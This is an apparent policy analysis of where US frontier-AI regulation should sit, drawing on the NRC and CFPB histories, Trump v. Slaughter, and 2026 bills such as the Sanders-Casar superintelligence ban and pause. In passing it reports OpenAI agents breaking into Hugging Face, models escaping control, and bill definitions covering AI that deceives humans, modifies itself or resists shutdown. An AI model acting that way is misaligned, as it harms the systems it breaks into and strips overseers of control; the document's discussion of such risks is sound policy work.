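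The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported later that year that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given priority to overall safety. One NRC member had said the agency was still geared to nurturing a growing industry.

The investigators criticized how the NRC handled safety problems that affected several plants. The NRC called such a problem "generic" and could then license each plant without solving it. This would have been acceptable if the NRC had strict procedures for solving generic problems on time, but the investigators thought the label was often a convenient way to postpone a difficult decision. In their findings on the *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, they also blamed an "old AEC attitude" for its reluctance to apply new standards to plants it had already licensed. An AI agency could easily adopt the same procedure by accident,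 because many problems with AI models are generic in this sense. If every model has some vulnerability to jailbreaks, the agency could approve each one on the ground that the whole industry was working on the problem.

Malfunctions like the one at Three Mile Island had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to analyse operating data and decided to station at least two inspectors at every plant. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a review of the agency's first five years by Congress's auditors, the GAO, called for "more aggressive leadership". The President's Commission recommended replacing the NRC's five members with a single administrator answerable to the president, but Congress kept the five-member commission.

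The split may still have helped despite these criticisms. Walker thinks the goal of developing nuclear power was less likely to override safety decisions at the NRC than at the AEC. A new agency that takes over its predecessor's staff can start quickly, but it can also keep the attitudes that discredited the old agency.

The industry's supporters make the opposite complaint. President Trump said in Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorized since 1978 had begun commercial operation. He also accused the NRC, which charges applicants by the hour, of using long reviews to collect more fees. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it had spent more than $500 million preparing an application for one design. It applied at the end of 2016 and got the NRC's design approval in 2020. Devanney argues in *TMI Lessons*, a critical essay on Three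 Mile Island, that reorganization did nothing to align the NRC's goals with society's need for cheap, clean electricity. The public blames a regulator for an accident but seldom thanks it for a plant that runs well, so its staff have a reason to delay.

The NRC was not the only cause of the slowdown, since it could not license reactors that nobody wanted to build. GAO described the agency's first five years, most of which came before Three Mile Island, as a period of continuing plant cancellations. Congress still took the complaint seriously, and in 2024 it told the NRC to add to its mission statement that it would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

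Trump's order went much further, requiring the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations and cut staff. It limited the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that the AEC had overruled in 1956, to the minimum work required by law. It also barred the NRC from reconsidering risks that the Energy or Defense Department had already dealt with in testing a design. A companion order directed the Energy Department to approve some test reactors itself. The orders returned part of the safety judgement to the successor of the AEC, the agency that had promoted nuclear power and that Congress had stripped of licensing fifty years earlier.

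In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the NRC, without giving a cause. The 1974 Act lists only inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removal. The NRC also gave the order high priority. When federal funding lapsed, it stopped normal operations but continued work on the order and critical health and safety functions, according to a notice on its website.

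### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Before 2010, seven federal agencies shared the job of protecting borrowers, and most of them considered their other work more important. The Federal Reserve had been able to ban unfair mortgage lending since 1994 but issued broad rules only in 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. Some bank regulators depended on fees from the banks they supervised, and a bank could switch regulators. Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's proposed AI charter authority would also depend on fees, but AI companies would have no rival federal regulator to switch to.

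President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010. The act abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over powers from older agencies a year later. In the meantime, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor who had proposed such an agency in 2007, led the preparations from the Treasury. The CFPB also inherited rules under 18 consumer laws and some of the older agencies' staff.

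The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had no director when it opened. The inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had advised that the bureau could use its inherited powers over banks, but not its new ones over payday lenders and other firms outside banking, until the Senate confirmed a director. Forty-four Republican senators said they would block any nominee unless Congress replaced the single director with a board and put the bureau's budget under annual appropriations. They blocked Richard Cordray in December 2011. Obama appointed him without the Senate in January 2012, claiming that the Senate was in recess. The Supreme Court later held that other appointments from the same day were invalid. The Senate confirmed Cordray in July 2013, and he then reapproved his earlier decisions to protect them from legal challenge.

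| | NRC | CFPB |
|---|---|---|
| President signs the law | 11 October 1974 | 21 July 2010 |
| Agency takes over existing powers | 19 January 1975 | 21 July 2011 |
| What it inherits | The AEC's licensing staff, rules and pending cases | Rules and some staff from several agencies |
| Leaders | Five members on opening day | A disputed appointment in January 2012, confirmation in July 2013 |
| New kinds of work | Few | Supervising lenders outside banking |

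The CFPB announced its first enforcement action on 18 July 2012, when it ordered Capital One to refund $140 million to credit card customers. That was just under two years after enactment, or one to two generations of frontier models at the pace *Certified Safe* estimated. For an AI commission that has to write new rules and hire specialists, two years is a better guide than the NRC's 100 days, but it may still be optimistic because the CFPB started with a large body of existing law. The fight over Cordray also shows how opponents who lose the vote on a new agency can try again when the Senate votes on its leader. Naming an acting head in the statute would prevent this only if the law also gave that person the agency's full powers.

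#### Money and the director

Congress tried to protect the CFPB from threats to its budget. Each year the director decides how much the bureau reasonably needs, up to a cap, and the Federal Reserve must provide it. The cap was originally 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses in 2009, adjusted upwards over time. Lenders challenged this arrangement, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

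The arrangement protected the bureau from Congress's appropriators but not from a director who didn't want the money. In January 2018 Mick Mulvaney, Trump's acting director, requested no money from the Federal Reserve for the next quarter and covered expenses from the bureau's reserve. Congress could have prevented this by setting a minimum payment that the director couldn't decline. It can also change the funding cap at any time, and in July 2025 it cut the cap from 12% to 6.5%.

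The 2010 law let the president remove the bureau's director only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down this protection by five votes to four, partly because the director held so much power alone. The ruling left the bureau and the director's powers in place, but the president could now dismiss the director for any reason. Joe Biden replaced the director as soon as he took office in 2021, and Donald Trump dismissed Biden's director, Rohit Chopra, in February 2025.

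Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became acting head that month. He told staff to stop work, closed the headquarters and declined the next payment from the Federal Reserve. In April the administration tried to dismiss all but about 200 of roughly 1,700 employees, though a federal judge had already ordered it not to dismantle the bureau. An appeals panel overturned her order in August, but in December the full appeals court set aside the panel's ruling to hear the case again. By then the administration was also arguing that the Federal Reserve could not lawfully pay the bureau because the Federal Reserve was losing money and had no earnings to pay from. The judge rejected that argument, and the litigation continued into 2026.

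Banks and lenders had wanted a weaker CFPB since 2010, and some welcomed these changes. They didn't have to win over its staff, because the president's appointee could stop the bureau's work. Presidential control can therefore have the same result for the public as industry capture.

### The power to dismiss commissioners

After the 2020 ruling, Congress could still hope that the members of a multi-member commission would keep their protection from dismissal. That hope rested on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court held that President Franklin Roosevelt could not dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy differences. The Court reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so its members did not exercise the president's executive power.

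In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by the 1935 decision. On 29 June 2026, six years after the CFPB ruling, the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

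Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove at will officials who exercise his executive power, and the Court overruled what remained of the 1935 decision. Roberts relied on three of the FTC's powers: writing rules with the force of law, deciding cases against companies in its own hearings, and suing on behalf of the United States. An AI licensing commission would need at least the first two, since it would set standards for models and rule on individual applications. More than two dozen agencies have similar protections against removal, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. The protection for the NRC's members is among those that now appear to have no force.

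Roberts argued that voters can hold a president responsible for regulation only if he controls the regulators, and that officials who are free of the president often become more subservient to Congress. His argument is a fair one about the AEC, which the Joint Committee constantly pressed to build reactors faster. It is less persuasive about the CFPB, where the president's control halted most of the agency's work while the laws it enforced remained in effect.

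Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, accused the majority of unsettling more than a century of practice and leaving lower courts to guess how far the ruling reaches. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, raised a problem that matters more for AI. Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had known that the president would control them, and it could now take them back only with enough votes to override a veto. Congress has not given anyone a general power to license AI models, so it can still take presidential control into account when deciding how much power to grant.

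Drafters also can't safely include the old protection against dismissal. In earlier cases the Court removed the unlawful clause and left the agency in place, and Roberts defended that approach in a footnote. If Congress now passed Warren and Graham's 2023 bill, its commission would probably keep its budget and its power to revoke licences, while the president could dismiss all five members at will.

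#### The Federal Reserve exception

The Court left room for a few bodies to keep their protections against removal. On the same day, it refused, by a 5–4 vote according to Ballotpedia, to let Trump remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's board while her lawsuit continued. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the decision narrowly, as about the administration's failure to let her argue her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes it more broadly, as upholding the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors.

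On either reading, an AI commission would find it hard to claim the same treatment. The Court tied the Federal Reserve's special position to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy in the country's early decades without full presidential control. Licensing new technologies has no comparable tradition. The Court also did not decide the status of judges on specialized bodies such as the Tax Court, so Congress might be able to protect judges who hear licensing appeals if it put them in a separate court.

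### What Congress could still promise an AI commission

The Congressional Research Service lists several ways for Congress to limit presidential influence without restricting the president's power to dismiss officials. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. A quorum rule can stop a commission from acting with too few members. If the law reserves some seats for the minority party, a supermajority rule can require at least one minority-party member to agree to each decision. For example, a five-member AI commission with no more than three members from one party could need four votes to approve a model.

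A four-vote rule would affect approvals and halts differently. If the president dismissed both minority members, the other three could not approve anything. If the law required a license before release, new models would then stay off the market, and developers would press the White House to fill the seats. But if halting a dangerous model also took four votes, the dismissals would leave the model running. Congress would do better to require four votes for approvals and let a simple majority, or even the chair, order a temporary halt. Requiring four votes would slow approvals, and a minority party could use its votes to hold up a model for reasons unrelated to safety.

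Congress can also control how the agency makes decisions. It could require the commission to publish its staff's test results, explain any departure from the staff's advice and defend its reasons in court. The Supreme Court has never questioned such general procedural rules, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rules would not protect commissioners from being fired, but they would make it harder to approve a friend's model or block a critic's without evidence. Under the 1956 procedure, the AEC could overrule its experts without publishing their report.

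Job protections for the staff are less certain. *Slaughter* did not settle whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers appointed by a department head, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may also affect the job protections of civil servants. The special appointees in S. 5616 would have had little protection anyway. An AI commission could reduce the risk of dismissals by hiring some of its evaluators through a university or a contractor, as the Energy Department does at most of its laboratories, but the government could still cancel the contract.

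A body that only tests models might be allowed more independence from the president than one that licenses them. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court repeated an older distinction between executive powers and powers to investigate and inform, and the second kind may count as helping Congress write laws. Congress could try to create a protected board that examined frontier models and reported its findings to Congress, as S. 2938 would have Energy do. Nobody knows whether the courts would accept this, especially if the board could force developers to hand over their models. The officials who granted or refused licences would still be removable by the president at will.

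## The 2026 bill that pauses advanced AI until a new agency exists

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban the most powerful AI and pause work on other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running. Nuclear plants and mortgage lenders, by contrast, kept operating while Congress set up the agencies that would regulate them. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The House sent its version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, probably because that committee handles the organization of the executive branch. The Senate version went to the Commerce Committee.

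### The permanent ban

The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as an AI system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Nobody could develop or deploy such a system, according to the sponsors' September release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The ban also covers owning or funding one, according to *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report by Hong Kong's HK01.

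The sponsors first set a lower threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 3 September summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That might have outlawed models already on sale. The later version is narrower, but a court would still have to decide how many domains count as "most" and whether to compare a system with an average person or an expert.

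The bill's second ban could take effect much sooner in practice. It covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Crowell & Moring lists other abilities, such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. The law firm presents these as the definition of superintelligence, but they closely match the precursors that HK01 describes.

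Read literally, the precursor ban would cover some models that companies were using in 2026, such as Mythos 5 and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might keep its model by training them out. But researchers have no reliable way to do that, and the skill that lets a model attack a network also lets it find the flaws that defenders need to fix.

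According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, executives and other decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and so could people with no connection to an AI company. HK01 reports that employees who don't make decisions would instead face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and cancels its charter, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

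### The pause

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in most of the other bills and low enough to cover GPT-4. The new secretary would adjust the threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train or modify a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. The ban on modification would include fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behavior.

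Models already on the market could apparently stay there, but their developers could not retrain them to fix a fault. A small separate filter, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5, would fall below the threshold, though a prosecutor could argue that adding it modified the system. The ten-person firm that adapts a large open model for hospitals would have faced testing requirements under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, but under this one it would have to stop work.

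The pause would also protect the leading companies. A company could keep selling a popular model, while a competitor that had just finished training a better one could not release it. Critics made a similar complaint about OpenAI's 2023 request for a licensing system, but under licensing a rival could at least apply.

The pause would end once the department was "fully staffed" and had established the required safety rules, according to The Standard. Federal agencies almost always have vacancies, so the pause might never end if "fully staffed" is read strictly. On a loose reading, the secretary could declare the department fully staffed with a dozen employees.

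### The department

The president would appoint the secretary, who would sit in the cabinet and take advice from a board of AI experts. Developers would submit plans before building an advanced system and need the department's approval before releasing it to the public. Tom's Guide reports that they would also need approval to develop one. The department would therefore control both training and release, the two steps that *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed to license separately. It could also order a company to change a dangerous system, disable it or disconnect it from the internet.

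Neither of the sponsors' September announcements gives a budget or staff size. That is a serious omission, because when the pause ends depends on the number of staff. An independent commission might have five members to appoint, but a cabinet department usually has a secretary, a deputy and several assistant secretaries who all need Senate confirmation. In June, another House member had introduced the *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would create a new department. AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors for the bill.

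### Who pays for delay

Suppose the new department took two years to start work, about as long as the consumer finance bureau took to bring its first case. Companies would normally finish one or two generations of frontier models in that time. Those models would reach the public without review under most of the bills, while Sanders and Casar's bill would keep anyone in the United States from building them.

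That difference changes who wants the agency to succeed.

| | Bill that adds a review | Bill that pauses development |
|---|---|---|
| The president nominates nobody | Companies release models unreviewed | The pause continues |
| Congress provides no money | Companies release models unreviewed | The pause continues |
| Who wants the agency open quickly | People worried about AI | AI companies |
| Who gains by obstructing it | AI companies | People who want AI stopped |

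Developers would lobby for the new agency to have a large budget and a quick start. Drug makers, which cannot sell a new drug without approval, accepted fees in 1992 so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. The FRONTIER Act would create none of this useful pressure. But developers want approvals, and undemanding rules are the quickest way to get them.

Senators who supported the pause could prolong it by refusing to confirm a secretary for the new department, as Republican senators once did with the director of the consumer finance bureau. A simple majority would be enough. They could also leave the department out of the budget, and although the president could veto that spending bill, he or she couldn't make Congress pass one that funded the department.

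Virginia's ban on uranium mining shows how a pause of this kind can last. In 1983 the state extended a temporary ban until the legislature set up a permit system. The legislature never did, although the owners of a large deposit lobbied for one, and in 2019 the Supreme Court let the ban stand. AI companies are much richer and have millions of users, so Congress would face far more pressure to end a pause. The pause would probably not last for decades, but a few years would be long enough to change which companies and countries lead in AI.

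If the law only adds a review, a president who opposes regulation can leave the office empty and companies will carry on, but under a pause, an empty office stops the industry he wants to help. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his administration would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If Congress forced this law on him, he would probably nominate a secretary within days, ask for a small staff and want the rules in weeks.

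The resulting department could be worse than none, because it would approve models under rules written to end the pause, and companies could cite its approval after an accident. Few people could challenge the rules in court, because a plaintiff must show a concrete injury and the danger from a badly tested model is spread across the public. Raising the threshold would be an even quicker way to weaken the pause. Unless the law limits this power, the secretary could set the threshold at 10^28 operations and exempt nearly every model without ending the pause.

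The president could also decline to enforce the law. Congress banned app stores from carrying TikTok from January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it. Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban, and Apple and Google restored the app. AI executives would have reason to be more cautious than Apple and Google were, because they could go to prison. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring a federal charge, so an executive who trained a model illegally in 2027 could be charged by a new administration in 2029. A pardon could remove that risk but might not stop a lawsuit to dissolve the company.

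Careful drafting would reduce these problems. Congress could replace "fully staffed" with conditions that outsiders can check, such as a minimum number of evaluators and a published set of tests that independent scientists have tried on existing models. It could fund the department's first years in the same law and name officials to run it until the Senate confirms a secretary. It could let an existing agency approve urgent repairs to released models during the pause. These changes would make it harder to cause a stalemate deliberately, but they would not stop a president from choosing a secretary who approves everything.

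### Supporters and critics

The sponsors rely heavily on the companies' own promises. Meta had said it would stop development if its technology became unsafe to operate without adequate safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar commitments. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, argues that none of them had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises, even though OpenAI needed nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face. This is a good argument for having someone other than the developer decide when to stop, but a weaker one for pausing every company, including those whose models have never escaped control.

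Some people who build the technology support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence" (2026). Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the present path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Their endorsements do not show how common such fears are inside the laboratories.

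Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that the government be able to block unsafe models and slow the use of AI to build more powerful AI, but he called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", Common Dreams reports. His main reason was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Others in the industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

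The objection that a pause would let China catch up is strongest if the department opens late. A six-month pause would use up part of the American lead, and a three-year pause might use up all of it. The sponsors want the department to work with the State Department on agreements abroad, and they would use export controls to hold other countries back. But a foreign government has little reason to sign an agreement if Congress has already stopped its main competitors. Casar has argued, correctly, that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk, but that does not answer the objection about China.

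The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Other safety advocates think slowing down would achieve too little. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said Amodei's plan would still allow AI progress to accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argued that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They said companies would then continue dangerous development with official approval.

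If Westover and Sheffield are right, their argument also counts against the department that Sanders and Casar want. Once the pause ended, the department's staff would examine plans and approve models one at a time, using the same unreliable tests. The permanent bans would remain, but officials would need those tests to decide which models the bans covered. The bill ties the end of the pause to hiring and rulemaking, which the department could finish before anyone knew how to measure the dangers.

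Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, wants the pause, regulation and the ban at the top of the Democratic agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that these are separate requests, so Congress could pass one without the others. Congress is unlikely to pass all three soon. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate, so the bill would need 11 Republicans even if all 56 incoming Democrats voted for it.

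### El-Sayed, Khanna and Lieu

Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, built on the Sanders and Casar bill in a framework that would also ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. He wants an independent AI safety agency instead of a cabinet department, and would require companies to report breaches, according to Crowell & Moring. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the agency's leaders as easily as a cabinet secretary if they issued licences. Choosing an agency over a department could still matter if it had several members from both parties, because dissenting members could publish their objections to a weak rule. But such an agency would need a quorum, so if it were combined with a pause, empty seats could also stop development. Vacancies left the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal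 employees, with too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who cosponsored the House bill, reportedly plans a Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a list of federal guardrails was in place. This is also a pause, but it depends on what a model can do instead of how much computation went into it. A hospital company would be exempt unless its model could help build better models, while a developer with an efficient new method could not avoid the ban by staying below a computation threshold. Someone would have to decide which models qualify before any new regulator existed, which could be difficult because companies already use AI to write code for AI research. Khanna would also make it a crime for employees to deploy unauthorized systems or disable technical safeguards,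 giving engineers a strong reason to refuse if a manager ordered a shortcut.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let AI development continue and have the Department of Homeland Security intervene only after certain catastrophic incidents. Using an existing department avoids the wait for a new agency, and Homeland Security already responds to cyberattacks around the clock through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. But that agency reportedly lost about a third of its staff in 2025 and has little experience testing frontier models. Developers would have no reason to press the department to write its rules quickly, and an AI system involved in an incident would keep running until the department recognized the incident.

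## The three homes compared on expertise, powers, capture and speed

None of the three homes does best on all four tests. The table gives the most important facts for or against each home, taken from the records of real agencies where possible and otherwise from the bills.

| Test | Commerce | Energy | New regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capacity | CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed, but it has only $10 million a year | NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude on top-secret computers in 2024, but the laboratories have little record on loss of control | No staff on the first day, unless Congress moves some in, as it did for the NRC |
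| Existing authority | A letter under export law took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days | Secrecy and technical-assistance rules that cover only nuclear subjects | Whatever its founding statute provides |
| Capture | Approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers after months of lobbying by Nvidia | Has research agreements with companies it would test, including OpenAI and Anthropic | No older mission, but the president could probably dismiss its heads at will |
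| Speed | About 90 minutes for Anthropic to obey the June letter; 180 days to write rules under the FRONTIER Act | 90 days to open a program under S. 2938, with no new money | 100 days for the NRC to open; almost two years for the CFPB to bring its first case |

### Technical capacity

Energy does best on expertise, though by less than the size of its laboratories suggests. It already has cleared scientists, secure buildings and classified computers, and Congress can't quickly provide these to another agency. Commerce could hire a good evaluator within weeks, but a top-secret clearance can take many months and a building for classified work can take years. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and clearances to replace a government review.

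Commerce can answer that its testers have the better public record, since CAISI's findings on ChatGPT Agent are public and NNSA's findings on Claude are not. Energy's weapons expertise is also a poor fit for some of the newest worries. OpenAI's agents didn't need that expertise to break into Hugging Face in July. Senator John Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, wants Congress to consider banning recursive self-improvement because AI systems might advance beyond human control. Knowing which questions about warheads are dangerous doesn't prepare a physicist for that problem.

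If loss of control is the main danger, CAISI with ten times its present budget might be a better tester than the Energy Department with no new money. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, calls CAISI the likely home of American AI regulation and suggests funding it through bills that Congress has to pass anyway. But CAISI's best public result dates from 2025, before it lost its director and one of its best-known researchers, so the result is weaker evidence of what its current staff can do.

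A new regulator would have to recruit from the same small group of people. If it succeeded, it would probably hire some of them from CAISI and the laboratories, so the government would gain fewer evaluators than the agency hired.

### Existing authority

Commerce wins this test easily because it is the only candidate that has stopped a frontier model. That advantage matters more than usual in 2027. Wiblin doubts that Congress has enough votes to override a veto of strong AI rules. Until such rules become law, Commerce can act against a closed model that foreigners use, while Energy cannot and a new regulator would not yet exist.

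Commerce's export-control power may not be a good foundation for a licensing system. It depends on the user's nationality and is exempt from ordinary judicial review, and no court has ruled on whether it covers remote use of a model. A licensing statute would give new powers to whichever agency Congress chose, so Commerce's lead would last only until the statute took effect. Commerce officials might then keep bargaining in private out of habit, much as the NRC's staff kept some of the AEC's attitudes after 1974. Congress could reduce that risk by forbidding Commerce to use export letters for dangers that the new law covers.

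### Capture

A new regulator would be somewhat better protected from capture by the industry. Commerce promotes exports and Energy wants AI models for its own research, while an AI commission would have no other work that depended on the companies' goodwill. Congress could also write Barkow's safeguards on money, hiring and later employment into the commission's founding law, before it had staff who might resist them or customs that might conflict with them.

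However, a regulator of one industry hears mostly from that industry. The Commerce Secretary also deals with steelmakers, fishing fleets and airlines, and can more easily risk angering an AI company. AI commissioners would deal every day with about five developers, hire from them and perhaps hope to work for them later. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, but investigators still found in 1979 that licensing plants had distracted it from safety. A ban on hiring from AI companies would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. A two-year ban on joining a developer after leaving the agency would deter fewer recruits.

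None of the three homes has much protection from the president. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive, and the board did so. Nvidia's exports need Commerce's permission. An official at Commerce, at Energy or on a commission who was deciding a case about such a company would know what the president wanted and, since *Trump v. Slaughter*, would probably know that he could fire them.

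### Speed

Commerce is the fastest in an emergency, as Anthropic found in June. The three homes are closer in speed on routine licensing, which needs rules and staff. The table assumes that the president signs the relevant statute on 1 March 2027. Its last column uses a May 2026 estimate from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every four months. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need.

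| Date | Event | Growth in task length since signing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2027 (90 days) | Energy opens its testing program under S. 2938 | 1.7 times |
| 28 August 2027 (180 days) | Commerce finishes its rules under the FRONTIER Act | 2.8 times |
| 29 February 2028 (365 days) | A new agency takes over existing powers, on the CFPB's timetable | 8 times |
| 26 February 2029 (728 days) | The new agency announces its first case, on the CFPB's timetable | About 63 times |

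If a model could do a 10-hour job when the president signed the law, its successors could do jobs of about 17, 28 and 80 hours on the first three dates, and of almost 16 working weeks by the date of the new agency's first case. The trend may not hold. If job length doubled every seven months instead, it would grow by factors of about 1.3, 1.8 and 3.3 by the first three dates. An eightfold increase in job length also doesn't mean an eightfold increase in danger. The measure rests largely on software work, so officials can learn little from it about whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen.

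Comparing a model with human experts costs more when the tasks are longer. Suppose an agency uses 50 tasks, with one expert attempting each. At 10 hours a task, the experts would work 500 hours. At 80 hours a task, they would work 4,000, or about two years of full-time work for one person. If the tasks grew longer between the law's signing and the agency's opening, a budget set at signing could be too small before the agency opened.

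The dates in the table mark different milestones. On 30 May Energy would only need to have a program in place, though it could quickly fine a developer that refused to take part. Commerce's rules would be ready six months before the new agency opened, but the FRONTIER Act would not require large developers' safety frameworks until 1 March 2028, the day after the new agency took over its powers, so much of that lead would disappear.

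Supporters of a new regulator can also point out that, on the NRC's 100-day timetable, an AI commission would open on 9 June 2027, before Commerce had finished its rules. But Commerce still has the advantage, because the commission, unlike the NRC, would have no existing rules to inherit.

### Training, release, export and auditors

How much each ranking matters depends on what the agency licenses. A training licence comes before there is a model to test, so the agency has to judge chips, data centers and the developer's plans. BIS knows who buys advanced chips. Energy's engineers run some of the world's largest computers and could tell whether a developer's account of its training run was plausible. With a new regulator, a ban on unlicensed training would pause training until the agency opened, whether or not the law's sponsors wanted that.

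If developers need a licence to release a model, the regulator's ability to test it matters most. This favours the Energy Department for weapons risks, but someone must then decide whether the model's benefits justify its risks, and weapons scientists aren't the right people to judge that. Staff numbers are also crucial, because every week of delay keeps a finished product off the market.

Commerce is the obvious choice for licensing exports. If Congress gave release licences to another body and left export licences with Commerce, a company selling worldwide would need two approvals for the same model, and the agencies could disagree. Something similar reportedly happened to Fable 5 in June.

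An agency that licenses auditors must be able to judge their methods and independence. Commerce already has staff who do related work, because NIST has accredited testing laboratories for decades under a voluntary program. However, checking how a laboratory calibrates its instruments is much easier than checking how it tests AI models for deception. Energy would have a conflict of interest, because its own laboratories might want the auditing business.

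Dario Amodei's proposal of 30 November would add a fifth object, the use of a model inside the company that built it. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that, under his outline, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". Officials couldn't enforce the waiting period from Washington, because nobody outside the company would see the model being used. The closest precedent is the NRC's resident inspectors, and NNSA also keeps federal staff at its laboratories to watch the contractors. Commerce's testers are used to working by invitation, which a developer can withdraw.

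### One body tests and another decides

Congress could split the work between agencies. Gottheimer and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Under their bill, Commerce would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, and the NSA would review the models. MeriTalk reports that a developer would have to give the NSA its model and information about training, safety tests and release plans. The reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

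The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. If a company submitted a model on 1 March and the NSA used the extension, the review would have to end by 30 April. Customers who saw the model on sale in May could not tell whether it had passed or the reviewers had run out of time unless the government told them.

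This arrangement would bring specialists with security clearances into the process without moving them to Commerce. It would also leave Commerce with little to decide, because the NSA's recommendations would in effect become the conditions of release. If a model later helped someone make a pathogen, Commerce could blame the NSA's review and the NSA could blame the rules. The NSA is strongest on cyberattacks, so it would probably have to borrow biologists from elsewhere.

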